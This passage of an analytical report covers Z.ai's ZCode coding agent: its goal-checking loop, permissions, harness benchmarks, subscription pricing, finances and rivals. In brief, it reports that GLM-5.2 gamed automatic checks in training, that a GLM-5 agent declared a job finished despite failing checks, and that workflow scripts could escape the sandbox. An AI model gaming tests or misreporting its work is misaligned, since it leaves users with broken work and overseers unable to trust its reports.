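3. The agent edits the files and runs commands, as in any other task.
4. It runs the tests.
5. ZCode judges the result from the changed files, command output and test results. A plan or a long effort does not count as evidence, and any unfinished item on the list rules out a verdict of "complete".
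6. If the goal is not met, another round begins. Otherwise ZCode stops.

A panel shows the progress, time and result of each round. The developer can pause the goal or close the app and return to it later.

mcp.directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code* describes the judgment as an independent step and reports Z.ai's name for the principle, "failed-closed": a confident model cannot declare a job finished when the check fails. How independent the step is depends on who does the judging. If the same model does it, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

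Some evidence suggests that this kind of checking helps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of software problems, tested three models, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. For all three, testing the code after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success, with harness, programming language and length of run held constant. This is a correlation, and agents may test more when the work is going well.

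The loop also depends on the goal. Copes recommends "make the test suite pass" over "make the app better" because only the first has a clear end. But an agent can also make a test suite pass by deleting the failing test. This is a concern with GLM-5.2, which found ways during training to pass automatic checks without doing the work.

Failed rounds also use tokens, so an impossible goal could exhaust a subscriber's allowance. Z.ai didn't add an automatic stop for runs that make no progress until 3 November, four months after the launch, according to Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Z.ai's notes. Anthropic and OpenAI document features similar to goals for Claude Code and Codex.

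### The August release

On 11 August, Z.ai announced the formal release of four features: Goals, subagents, remote control and idle-time tasks. It presented them as a move from conversational help to completing complex jobs independently, according to Eastmoney's *智谱ZCode用户突破100万，四项新功能上线* (2026). Most of these features were already in the app, and only idle-time tasks appear to have been new. The launch page had advertised Goals, "multi-agent collaboration" and control from chat apps, and the early-July version of Bitdoze's review lists Goals and phone control.

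Users can queue jobs that can wait, such as a weekly search for broken links. ZCode runs them when Z.ai's servers have spare capacity and doesn't count them against the usage allowance. This helps Z.ai, which is short of computing power, by moving some demand away from busy hours. Z.ai introduced the feature to subscribers gradually.

The main agent can open a separate conversation with a model, called a subagent, for one part of a job. Several subagents can work at the same time, and each sends only its own history. In the forty-call job described earlier, a single agent sends 1.96 million tokens. Two subagents making twenty calls each would send 580,000 apiece, or 1.16 million together, plus whatever the main agent needs to divide the work and combine the results. The saving disappears if both have to read the same files.

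When Copes tried ZCode after the August release, users could define specialized subagents in Claude Code but not in ZCode. Copes uses such agents for larger jobs and gave this as a reason to keep ZCode as a second tool. On 19 September Z.ai added workflows, in which a script directs several subagents. From 12 October, each subagent in a workflow could use a different model.

### Permissions, remote control and other companies' models

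An agent that works alone for hours can do damage, for example by deleting files. By default, ZCode asks before it runs sensitive commands, Techzine reported at the launch. Users can also choose other modes. In one, ZCode asks before every change. In another, it edits files without asking. In plan mode, it presents a plan for approval before it starts. "Full access" removes most of the prompts. When Copes's agent needed permission to run a command, a card offered three choices: allow it once, allow commands of that pattern throughout the project, or refuse.

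The prompts conflict with the purpose of Goals, because a job that stops at midnight to ask a question must wait until morning for an answer. Dragos suggests combining Goals with full access or automatic editing. Copes would reserve full access for disposable projects, and the release notes support Copes's more cautious advice. Until 3 November, ZCode could allow high-risk operations even in plan mode, and subtasks did not always have the same restrictions as the main session. Ten days later, Z.ai fixed a flaw that let workflow scripts escape the sandbox meant to limit what they can reach.

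Users can also control ZCode remotely. They can scan a code to open the same session on their phone as on the desktop, or connect ZCode to WeChat, Feishu (a Chinese workplace chat app) or Telegram. By sending messages in the chat app, they can check a task, start another, change the project or model, and choose a permission mode. Someone who got into the chat account might therefore be able to direct an agent on the owner's computer. Z.ai added account login to phone control on 20 October, describing it as more secure.

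The work runs on the desktop, and Copes's statement that the code stays there applies only to the phone connection. Copes also explains that ZCode sends prompts and relevant code to Z.ai whenever it uses the Coding Plan, and in September it emerged that the app had been uploading more than that.

To use their own key, developers choose a provider in the settings or enter its address, then paste in the key. By November, the choices Dragos lists had grown to include MiniMax and Xiaomi.

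ZCode also makes it easy to switch from Claude Code. During setup, it copies the project instructions from CLAUDE.md into AGENTS.md, which it now reads instead. Other agents can also read AGENTS.md, so switching from ZCode to one of them is about as easy.

### Does GLM work better in its official harness?

Developers can run GLM in many harnesses, so Z.ai needs to give them a reason to choose its own. On its launch page, Z.ai promises that GLM is "tuned for ZCode", which makes it "faster and steadier". *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an August post in which Z.ai reported a gain of 2.4 percentage points over Claude Code with the same GLM model. In June, Z.ai had still labelled Claude Code the best harness for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench.

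A better harness can certainly help a model complete an individual job it had failed. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes GLM-5 trying to build the graphics program POV-Ray. The model used much of its time on long downloads, then reported the job as finished although its checks had failed repeatedly. After a change to the harness, the same model worked in shorter stages, inspected what it had downloaded and repaired the failed check before finishing. ZCode could plausibly improve results if Z.ai knows of many such patterns in its models' behavior and has designed ZCode around them.

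Training could have a similar effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records of work in one harness lost up to 29 points in another. If Z.ai trains GLM on work done in ZCode, the model may perform worse in other harnesses.

Public leaderboards seem to show that a model's score depends heavily on its harness. *Position* (2026), a paper criticizing coding benchmarks, found differences of 20 points or more between harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a smaller gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 52.1 per cent in one harness and 57.8 per cent in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

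Such gaps can have causes other than the quality of the harness. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Scores also vary by chance, because a model does not solve exactly the same tasks each time. In another study they cite, the scores of ten runs with the same setup on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

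Liu and Han therefore compared changing the harness with repeating a run. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source agent) and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The agents had no access to the web, where agents in earlier runs had found the published solutions. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed the result on 13 per cent of tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model changed the result on 26 per cent. No harness was best for every model.

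One of the seven was GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller and cheaper version of GLM-5.3. The table shows its two runs in each harness.

| Harness | Tasks solved, out of 45 | Cost per attempt (yuan) | Instructions and tool list sent with each call (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 22, then 19 | 1.81, then 2.09 | 16,600 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 20, then 18 | 0.97, then 1.06 | 800 |
| OpenCode | 18, then 18 | 0.56, then 0.52 | 7,000 |

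Over both runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 and OpenCode 36, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in cost is much clearer, at 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code sends more text with every call and seems to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Z.ai bears that extra cost under the flat-fee Coding Plan.

The harness mattered less for the full GLM-5.3. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran the model in OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and another small harness, Pi, and GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three. Across 642 tasks and three models, including GLM-5.3, the choice of harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7 per cent and the task itself 32 per cent. The benchmark did not include Claude Code, the expensive harness in Liu and Han's test, so the two cost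 results are compatible.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested longer work, in which each request builds on the code left by the previous one. It ran four models on 58 such chains in Codex, OpenHands and Pi. Between 67 and 90 per cent of the chains had the same result as in mini-SWE-agent. Some of the other results would probably have changed even in a repeat run with the same agent.

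There are exceptions, some of them large. With one Qwen model on the easier SWE-bench tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, and this small design choice is the likely cause. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, produced an even bigger effect by shortening old tool results and stepping in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. But the model had only 20,480 tokens of context. GLM-5.2's window is almost fifty times larger, so ZCode has much less to gain from this technique except on very long jobs.

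None of this tests whether a model does best in its own maker's harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tests this for Anthropic and OpenAI, using 80 private tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 per cent in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 per cent in deepagents, which works with several companies' models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 per cent in OpenAI's harness and 54.4 per cent in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, though the test was too small to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

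The makers' harnesses did seem cheaper. Deepagents cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task as the maker's harness with GPT-5.5 and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus 4.8, although missing records could reverse the Opus result. But in Liu and Han's test, DeepSeek's harness cost slightly more with DeepSeek's own model than any of the other three harnesses. It solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, which was within the range of the others.

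No independent experiment appears to have compared GLM in ZCode with GLM in another harness. The Belgian research centre imec tested GLM-5.3-Flash on 64 tasks, but it used Claude Code, Codex and Pi, not ZCode. The only figure for this comparison is therefore the 2.4 points reported by Z.ai itself.

A gain that small is also hard to establish. Liu and Han calculate that running 445 tasks once in each harness can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a 2.4-point difference would take roughly 2,000 tasks. Cost differences between harnesses would be easier to detect because they can be several times larger than the variation between repeat runs.

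## What was free, what was charged and how Z.ai could profit

Price gave developers a clearer reason to try ZCode than the small performance gain Z.ai reported. The app was free at its July launch, and Z.ai also gave new users a free trial of its models and existing GLM Coding Plan subscribers extra usage at no charge. Only the app was permanently free, so after the trial a developer needed a Coding Plan, a key for another company's model or a model running on their own machine.

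### The July offer

Shen reported that the trial gave new users 5 million free tokens, while The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2026) reported up to 5 million a day for five days. The daily figure is almost certainly correct, and Shen's number was probably the allowance for one day. Bitdoze's *Zcode Review* (2026), from 3 July, also describes a daily allowance, split into 3 million tokens for GLM-5.2 and 2 million for GLM-5-Turbo, a lighter model. In November, Dragos described the same trial with GLM-5.3 in place of GLM-5.2.

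The whole trial therefore came to 25 million tokens, which an agent can use up quickly. The forty-call job described earlier sends 1.96 million, so the daily GLM-5.2 allowance would cover about one and a half such jobs. With perfect caching, the trial's 15 million GLM-5.2 tokens would cost about $4.70 at Z.ai's pay-per-token prices.

The 50 per cent bonus for subscribers worked by making ZCode use up their allowance more slowly. GLM-5.2 normally consumed the allowance at three times the standard rate during peak hours (14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time) and at the standard rate otherwise. According to Bitdoze, ZCode lowered these rates to 2 and 0.67 times the standard rate, so an allowance lasted one and a half times as long in either period. Subscribers who kept using GLM in Claude Code got no bonus. The offer ended on 31 July.

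On its launch page, Z.ai advertised Lite at $16.20 a month, Pro at $64.80 and Max at $144, each 10 per cent below the list price. The discount may have required quarterly payment, as the same discount did in China, according to the Chinese price comparison *2026国内AI编程订阅横评* (天天时讯广角, 2026). Paying yearly lowered the monthly prices to $12.60, $50.40 and $112, according to *GLM’s Coding Plan*, a blog post by the software vendor HyScaler.

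Pro included five times as much usage as Lite, and Max twenty times as much. Each Lite-sized unit therefore cost $16.20 on Lite, $12.96 on Pro and $7.20 on Max. The larger plans were cheaper per unit only for people who used them heavily. A developer who needed three units would have paid $64.80 for Pro, or $21.60 per unit used.

The Lite plan allowed about 80 prompts every five hours and 400 a week, according to Z.ai's *Plan Update Announcement* (2026). At peak times, each GLM-5.2 prompt counted as three, which reduced the five-hour allowance to about 27. The original $3 plan had allowed 120 prompts every five hours, with an older model.

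### From prompts to credits

Z.ai was still short of computing power when it launched ZCode. In China it had sold the Coding Plan in limited daily batches since January, according to 天天时讯广角. 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026) reported that Z.ai replaced the prompt limits with token-based credits on 30 July and announced the next day that sales in China had resumed. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* says the plan became available to all users in August.

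Z.ai's guide to the plan, *Overview*, gives the formula for GLM-5.3:

credits = (6.9 × fresh input tokens + 1.7 × cached input tokens + 24 × output tokens) ÷ 10,000

GLM-5.3-Flash uses about a third as many credits. Z.ai halves the charge for either model outside peak hours, which now fall only on weekdays. Peak hours are in the middle of the night in New York but cover much of the morning in Paris, so an American working normal hours gets about twice as much use from the plan as someone who works only at peak times.

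The forty-call job uses about 379 credits at peak times, assuming perfect caching and not counting output. On that basis, Lite's 10,000 weekly credits cover 26 such jobs at peak times and 53 at other times, though subscribers can use no more than a fifth of the weekly credits in any five hours.

| Plan | July price per month | July usage (Lite = 1) | July price per unit | List price per month from September | Weekly credits | Monthly price per 10,000 weekly credits |
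|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $16.20 | 1 | $16.20 | $18 | 10,000 | $18.00 |
| Pro | $64.80 | 5 | $12.96 | $80 | 60,000 | $13.33 |
| Max | $144 | 20 | $7.20 | $168 | 140,000 | $12.00 |

The later dollar prices come from MindStudio, another software vendor, although Z.ai's guide confirms the $18 price. Max has become worse value relative to Lite. In July it offered twenty times Lite's usage for nine times the list price, but it now offers fourteen times the usage for slightly more than nine times the price.

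Chinese prices support the $80 figure for Pro. Ma (2026) reported in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* that Pro rose from 149 to 538 yuan a month in China. The new Pro price is about $80, and the new Lite price of 118 yuan is about $18. The "passport tax" on foreign customers disappeared because Z.ai raised Chinese prices to the foreign level.

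Foreign customers also got less for their money, even though Lite still cost $18. Z.ai had valued the old monthly allowance at 15 to 30 times the fee, based on its API prices. It advertises the credit plans as saving "up to 92%" against the API, but only customers who work entirely outside peak hours can save that much. Even then, the credits are worth 12.5 times the fee, less than the bottom of the old range. Used for the forty-call job, Lite's credits are worth about four times the fee during peak hours and eight times outside them.

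Dragos lists the same API prices for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2, so the fall in value came from smaller allowances. But subscribers got a better model. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completes over 50 per cent more tasks than GLM-5.2 in its own coding evaluation, so the price per completed task may have risen much less than the price per token.

Existing customers fared better than newcomers, though not all of them did. Subscribers to the plans withdrawn in July could keep renewing on the old terms. But in April, Z.ai had stopped automatic renewal of its oldest plans, which had no weekly cap, and offered eligible subscribers a 50 per cent discount to move to newer ones. Some customers who had escaped February's price rise therefore soon lost their original terms. That change fits the switching-cost model somewhat better than February's increase did, although a company short of computing power would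 also want to end uncapped plans.

The credit allowances had not changed when Dragos reviewed the plan in November. On 13 November, Amplifying found that Z.ai was still advertising promotional prices, with final terms shown at checkout.

### What the app adds

ZCode and the Coding Plan each work without the other, so Z.ai can profit from the app only if people prefer to use them together.

It has mostly done this through special offers. In September, subscribers could use GLM-5.3-Flash in ZCode without spending credits from 23:00 to 09:00 Singapore time, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash Usage Campaign* (2026). In most other tools, their allowance for the model only doubled. Those hours are night in China but 8:00 to 18:00 in California, so a developer there could have used the model for a full working day at no extra charge. Z.ai planned to end the campaign on 20 September but extended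 it to 7 October.

Z.ai also gave new users free GLM-5.3 tokens that worked only in ZCode and expired at the end of the promotion, according to MindStudio. Z.ai limited the second round to 50,000 packs. When it announced a million ZCode users on 11 August, it restored every Coding Plan subscriber's allowance in full, whichever tool they used, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱：ZCode全面升级* (2026).

Despite Z.ai's shortage of computing power, the night-time campaign and the free idle-time tasks cost it little, because they used capacity that would probably have gone unused. However, they give users no reason to stay once the offers end.

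Tuning could be a more lasting advantage, but the only measured gain is the 2.4 percentage points Z.ai reported. Efficient caching has mattered more to subscribers since credits replaced prompt limits, because a wasteful harness now uses up their credits, whereas Z.ai previously paid for the waste. If caching failed completely, the forty-call job would use 1,352 credits instead of 379, and Lite would cover seven such jobs a week at peak times instead of 26. If ZCode caches better than other harnesses, the same subscription will cover more work in it, but Z.ai has published no comparison.

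The app also gives Z.ai a direct relationship with its customers. A new user can click "Connect", sign in to a Z.ai account and choose the Coding Plan. Connecting another company's model takes more steps, so some users with no strong preference probably choose Z.ai's plan. Z.ai can also promote new models and offers inside the app, which it cannot do in Claude Code.

Records of agents at work may be valuable too. Z.ai told shareholders that it gathers such records for training, partly through "the developer ecosystem". When subscribers use GLM in another harness, their prompts and files still pass through Z.ai's servers. ZCode can also detect what happens on the user's computer, such as whether they keep or undo a change. Z.ai did not say whether it trained on ZCode sessions.

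### What Z.ai's accounts show

Z.ai's latest results cover the six months to 30 June 2026, the day before it began promoting ZCode worldwide, so they show only the business that the app was meant to expand. In that period, Z.ai lost RMB2.07 billion on revenue of RMB954 million (about $142 million).

| January to June | 2025 (RMB million) | 2026 (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 191 | 954 |
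| Open platform and API revenue | 29 | 825 |
| Gross profit on that revenue | –0.1 | 203 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Loss | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Loss, adjusted by Z.ai | 1,752 | 1,964 |

Z.ai's open platform and API business, which includes the Coding Plan, had a gross margin of 24.6 per cent, up from slightly below zero a year earlier. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for Z.ai is mostly computing. Revenue from these customers as a group therefore covered the cost of running the models for them, but not the cost of developing the models, because research and development spending was more than ten times the category's gross profit.

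Z.ai reported a narrower loss, mainly because an accounting charge related to its investors' shares shrank from RMB429 million to RMB22 million. Excluding that charge, share-based pay and listing costs, the loss grew by 12 per cent.

Z.ai also spent a lot of cash on computing. Prepayments, mainly for computing services, rose from RMB116 million to RMB1.24 billion in six months, and unpaid computing bills almost doubled to RMB1.43 billion. Some of this computing is for training, so not all of it is a cost of serving customers.

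Z.ai gives no revenue, margin or subscriber count for ZCode or the Coding Plan. Besides pay-per-token sales, the platform category probably includes the Claw Plan, a separate subscription launched in March. The Claw Plan passed 400,000 subscribers within 20 days, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

Companies normally spread a subscription fee over the months it covers and record it as revenue earned "over time". Z.ai recorded only RMB100 million this way in its accounts for the half-year. If it treats Coding Plan fees like this, they made up at most 12 per cent of platform revenue, and pay-per-token customers provided most of the rest.

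Usage also grew faster outside the Coding Plan than within it. From the start of the year to the end of August, the platform's token volume grew more than fortyfold, while Coding Plan usage grew about 23-fold. Daily usage by the ten largest customers grew 98-fold.

The platform's margin also allows a rough estimate of how long subscribers must stay to cover the cost of ZCode's free trial. At 24.6 per cent, an $18 Lite subscription earns $4.43 of gross profit a month. Serving the GLM-5.2 part of a fully used trial would cost about $3.50. If one trial user in ten subscribes, that subscriber has to stay for eight months to cover all ten trials, not counting the cost of building the app. The period would be shorter if people use only part of the trial, as most probably do, and longer if the subscriber uses the plan heavily.

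### Cheaper models or subsidized prices?

Z.ai's models are probably cheap to run. GLM-5.3-Flash uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token, and GLM-5.2 also uses only a fraction of its parameters. Z.ai reports that its cost per token fell by 80 per cent from the start of 2026. The company had already claimed lower unit costs and "core pricing power" in its annual results. The platform's positive margin supports these claims, since it means Z.ai did not sell every token below cost.

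But the cost reductions are hard to reconcile with the size of the margin. The platform's margin was 18.9 per cent in 2025. If costs per token had fallen by 80 per cent while API prices roughly doubled, as Z.ai reports, the margin should have risen to about 90 per cent, but the half-year average was 24.6 per cent. Timing may explain part of the gap, since that average includes months before most of the changes. The savings may also apply only to some of Z.ai's computers, or cheap subscriptions may have held the margin down. If the savings were real and general, the margin should be much higher in the second half of 2026.

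The evidence for a subsidy is strongest for the Coding Plan before August. An allowance worth 15 to 30 times the fee at API prices looks like an enormous discount, but API prices include a profit and few subscribers use everything they pay for. Suppose serving a customer costs 75 per cent of the API price, in line with the platform's margin. Z.ai then breaks even on a subscription when

share of allowance used = 1 ÷ (0.75 × value of allowance ÷ fee)

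For the old plans, the break-even share is between 4 and 9 per cent, so a subscriber who used a tenth of the allowance would have cost more to serve than they paid. For the forty-call job on the new Lite plan, it is about 17 per cent off-peak and 34 per cent at peak times. The true cost may be well below 75 per cent of the API price, especially at night. Z.ai has also not published how much of their allowance subscribers use. Still, the change to credits greatly reduced Z.ai's risk of losing money on heavy users.

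The platform's positive margin does not rule out losses on subscriptions. For example, if the Coding Plan brought in RMB100 million and pay-per-token sales had a margin of 40 per cent, the plan would have cost RMB187 million to run, and the platform would still have shown the reported profit. Such losses could explain the price rises, but the shortage of computing power could explain them equally well.

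Any remaining subsidy is much smaller for GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai says the model's API price is a tenth of GLM-5.2's, but Flash uses a third as many credits as GLM-5.3. At peak times, a Lite subscriber who runs only Flash gets usage worth about 1.2 times the fee, so the subscription saves little over paying by the token.

Z.ai's investors subsidize all of its prices in the broader sense that customers do not pay for the research behind the models. At the first half's margin, platform revenue would have to grow about tenfold for its gross profit to cover research spending alone. But less than two weeks after ZCode's launch, Z.ai raised about RMB27 billion by selling new shares, enough to cover more than six years of losses at the rate of early 2026.

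## ZCode's price and features against five rivals, July to December 2026

When ZCode launched in July 2026, its cheapest plan cost $16.20 a month. Codex and GitHub Copilot had cheaper plans, while Claude Code and Cursor started at $20. By December, ZCode's entry price had risen to $18 and Cursor's had fallen to $8.

The table shows prices for individuals, before tax. Copilot's prices are the ones GitHub announced for 1 June, and the $8 Codex plan is listed in *Codex Pricing*, OpenAI's price list from May.

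| Product | Free model use | Cheapest paid plan (July, then December) | Top individual plan (July, then December) | How the company meters use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode | Five-day trial | $16.20, then $18 | $144, then $168 | Prompts, then weekly credits based on tokens |
| Claude Code | None | $20, then $20 | $200, then Ultra (above $100) | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| Codex | Limited | $8 (May list) | $200, then $500 | Messages per five hours, with credits for extra use |
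| Cursor (later Grok Build) | Limited | $20, then $8 | $200, then $200 | Dollars of model use, then a weekly pool |
| GitHub Copilot | Limited | $10 (June list) | $100 (June list) | Dollars of model use per month |
| Antigravity | Limited | – | Ultra (–) | Quotas that differ for Gemini and Claude |

Anthropic's earlier price page listed two sizes of its Max plan, one at $100 a month with five times the usage of the $20 Pro plan and one at $200 with twenty times. By November, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, only the $100 plan was called Max, and there was a larger plan called Ultra. Ultra probably replaced the $200 plan.

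Cursor's lower entry price applies only to developers who use Grok models, and some others now pay more than twice what they paid in July. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and since October has sold it as part of a subscription that also covers the Grok chatbot and paid features of the social network X. Cursor's *Pricing* lists an $8 plan that works only with SpaceX's own Grok models. Developers who want Claude in Cursor need at least the $30 plan and also pay Anthropic's list price for every token. In July, the $20 plan included $20 of model use. The same $20 of Claude now brings the monthly bill to $50.

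### Free app or free model

ZCode's free model use ended after five days, whereas most of its rivals gave away some every month.

OpenAI includes Codex in the free version of ChatGPT, but not the cloud service that runs jobs on OpenAI's computers. Cursor's free plan allows a limited number of agent requests, and Copilot's free plan includes code completions, some chat and some agent use. Posts by Antigravity subscribers also mention a free plan. But No Code MBA's *Claude Code Pricing* (updated in October 2026) says Anthropic's free plan does not include Claude Code.

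ZCode's trial may have been more generous while it lasted. It provided 25 million tokens, whereas OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub say only that their free use is limited. But a student who writes a little code every week would soon have had to pay Z.ai or connect an API key from another provider, and could have kept using Codex or Copilot for free.

OpenAI also improved free use of Codex. According to a list of changes kept by Morph, it began offering GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest new model, to free users of the desktop app on 22 September. Through the API, Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai used in its own promotions that month, has similar prices of about $0.14 and $0.44, a tenth of GLM-5.2's.

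### What about $20 a month buys

The cheapest plans with a substantial allowance cost about $20 in July, but the companies state those allowances in different units. The forty-call job from earlier sections, again assuming perfect caching and no output, provides a rough conversion for some of them.

On ZCode's $18 Lite plan, the weekly credits introduced in August cover about 114 such jobs a month with GLM-5.3 at peak times, or about 229 at other times.

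According to Amplifying, Cursor's $20 plan in July included $20 of model use at API prices, plus a bonus. At $1.38 per job for Claude Opus 4.7, the $20 of use covers 14 jobs. Copilot's Pro plan costs $10 and includes $15 of use. A developer who spends $10 more on use has $25 of use in total, enough for 18 jobs if GitHub charges Anthropic's list price.

Codex's $20 Plus plan allowed 15 to 80 messages every five hours with GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. The forty-call job starts with one message, but OpenAI warns that long jobs use much more of the allowance than short ones. A developer who runs many such jobs can therefore expect close to 15 messages every five hours, and weekly limits may reduce that further.

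A subscriber to Claude Code's $20 Pro plan cannot work out how many jobs the fee covers. Anthropic's description of Max as five times Pro does not help, and Amplifying describes the allowance as a "dynamic" five-hour window shared with Anthropic's other products.

Messages vary in size, which is why the top of OpenAI's range is more than five times the bottom. Credits are no better for comparison, because each company defines its own. One Z.ai credit covers about 5,900 cached tokens of GLM-5.3 at peak times and twice as many off-peak. GitHub ties its credits to dollars, and OpenAI sells credits mainly to people who have used up their plan.

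In Snowflake's test, GLM-5.2 used about twice as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.7. If GLM-5.3 is similar, ZCode's figures should be halved, to between 57 and 114 jobs a month. That is still three to eight times as many as $20 bought in Cursor or Copilot with Opus 4.7, though Opus would have finished a larger share of jobs at the first attempt.

Copilot's users can spend the whole month's allowance in one day, but ZCode's cap limits a Lite subscriber to about five forty-call jobs per five-hour period during peak hours. ZCode therefore suits someone who works a little every day better than someone who writes software one weekend a month.

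### Cost per task

A better comparison gives several agents the same tasks and totals the cost, as Artificial Analysis does in its Coding Agent Index. The June version ran each combination of harness and model on 358 tasks and averaged the results over three runs. The tasks came from three benchmarks, which cover fixing bugs, working in a terminal and answering questions about existing code, according to BestHub's *Which AI Coding Agent Reigns Supreme in 2026?*. Artificial Analysis priced the tokens at API rates, so the costs are not what subscribers paid.

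The table combines results from Amplifying's *Cursor*, dated 9 June, with results from its comparison of Claude Code and Codex, which may use a slightly different version of the index. The setting in brackets is how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Harness and model | Score | Average cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 (max) | 77.2 | $4.62 | – |
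| Codex, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 65.3 | $4.33 | – |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 62.9 | $0.07 | 1.4 million |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 (medium) | 61.2 | $1.47 | 1.5 million |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (medium) | 57.8 | $1.61 | 1.5 million |

Claude Code and Codex ran at high reasoning settings and Cursor at a medium one, so most of the cost gap between Cursor and the other two probably doesn't come from the harness. Amplifying calls these figures costs per completed task, but Artificial Analysis labels them costs per task. If they include failed attempts, each success cost roughly $6.00 in Claude Code and $6.60 in Codex, which would make Claude Code the cheaper of the two instead of the more expensive.

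Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored slightly higher in Cursor than Opus 4.7 and used almost as many tokens. Opus cost 21 times as much per task, almost entirely because of its higher price per token. The $20 of usage in Cursor's old Pro plan would have paid for about 286 tasks with Composer, at $0.07 each, or 14 with Opus.

Cursor built Composer on open models from Moonshot, one of Z.ai's Chinese competitors, although Cursor says that more than 85 per cent of the work in version 2.5 is its own. American developers could therefore get a cheap model with Chinese origins, in a tool many of them already knew, before Z.ai promoted ZCode. GLM was not obviously cheaper, since the two earlier estimates of its cost, $0.20 and $0.46 per task, are both well above Composer's, although they come from different tests.

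None of these results come from ZCode. BestHub reports that an older GLM model, GLM-5.1, used 4.8 million tokens per task in Claude Code, the most of any combination. At GLM-5.2's prices, that would cost at least $1.25 per task even if every token were cached, not much less than Opus 4.7 in Cursor. ZCode may well cost less, since Claude Code was also the most expensive of the three harnesses for GLM in Liu and Han's experiment.

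Later versions of the index are harder, so their scores can't be compared with June's. For example, Cursor's terminal tool fell from 57.8 to 46 with the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCursor CLI*. By December the index consisted of 322 tasks, each attempted three times. Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the coding part now gives no credit for a solution that fails an essential check.

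### Where ZCode was cheaper

ZCode was clearly cheaper than plans that include a stated dollar amount of model use. Copilot's paid plans include model use worth 1.5 to 2 times their fee. Cursor's old plans included use equal to the fee on the cheapest plan and twice the fee on the most expensive, $400 of use for $200, according to a reply on its forum, *Question about Sonnet 4 costs and the Ultra plan*. ZCode Lite's credits are worth four to eight times its fee when used for the forty-call job. Someone who works on long jobs every day and is content with GLM would get much more for their money from ZCode.

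ZCode's advantage over Codex is doubtful. If 15 messages each started a job as expensive as those in the June test, one five-hour window on the $20 Plus plan would provide $65 of model use. Most jobs cost much less, but even at a fifth of that cost, a developer who filled one window a day would get more than $20 of use in two days, unless a weekly limit intervened. Plus probably gives heavy users model use worth several times its fee, as ZCode does, and with a stronger model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* confirms that Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

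ZCode's middle plan was expensive for the many people who did not need the extra model use it included. It cost $80 a month in the autumn, compared with $39 for Copilot's middle plan and $30 for Cursor's most popular plan, which both included less use. ZCode's top plan cost $168, less than the $200 plans from OpenAI and Cursor but more than Copilot's $100 plan.

Z.ai's pay-per-token price advantage also shrank. Morph reports that OpenAI halved prices with the GPT-6 generation, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. OpenAI's price for uncached input fell from nearly three times Z.ai's to less than one and a half times.

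Rivals' subscriptions got worse in some respects, which helped Z.ai. OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan on 10 September and brought it back later that month with a smaller allowance. Existing customers kept the old allowance until 29 October and then moved to the smaller one at the same price. OpenAI attributes the cut to its "increasingly efficient models" in *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. If the models need fewer tokens for the same job, subscribers may lose little, but OpenAI does not publish the size of the reduction. Z.ai had made a similar change a few weeks earlier when it replaced prompts with credits, so its subscribers had no obvious reason to leave for OpenAI.

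### Features in December

ZCode offered few features that its rivals lacked. Techzine wrote at the launch that ZCode resembled Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and several others in many ways, and that the feature most likely to appeal to developers in China was control through chat apps. The next table compares the products as of December.

| Product | Where developers use it | Models | Background and parallel work | Remote control | Source code |
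|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode | Desktop app, command line | GLM; others with the user's key | Subagents, workflows, idle-time tasks | Phone, WeChat, Feishu, Telegram | Closed |
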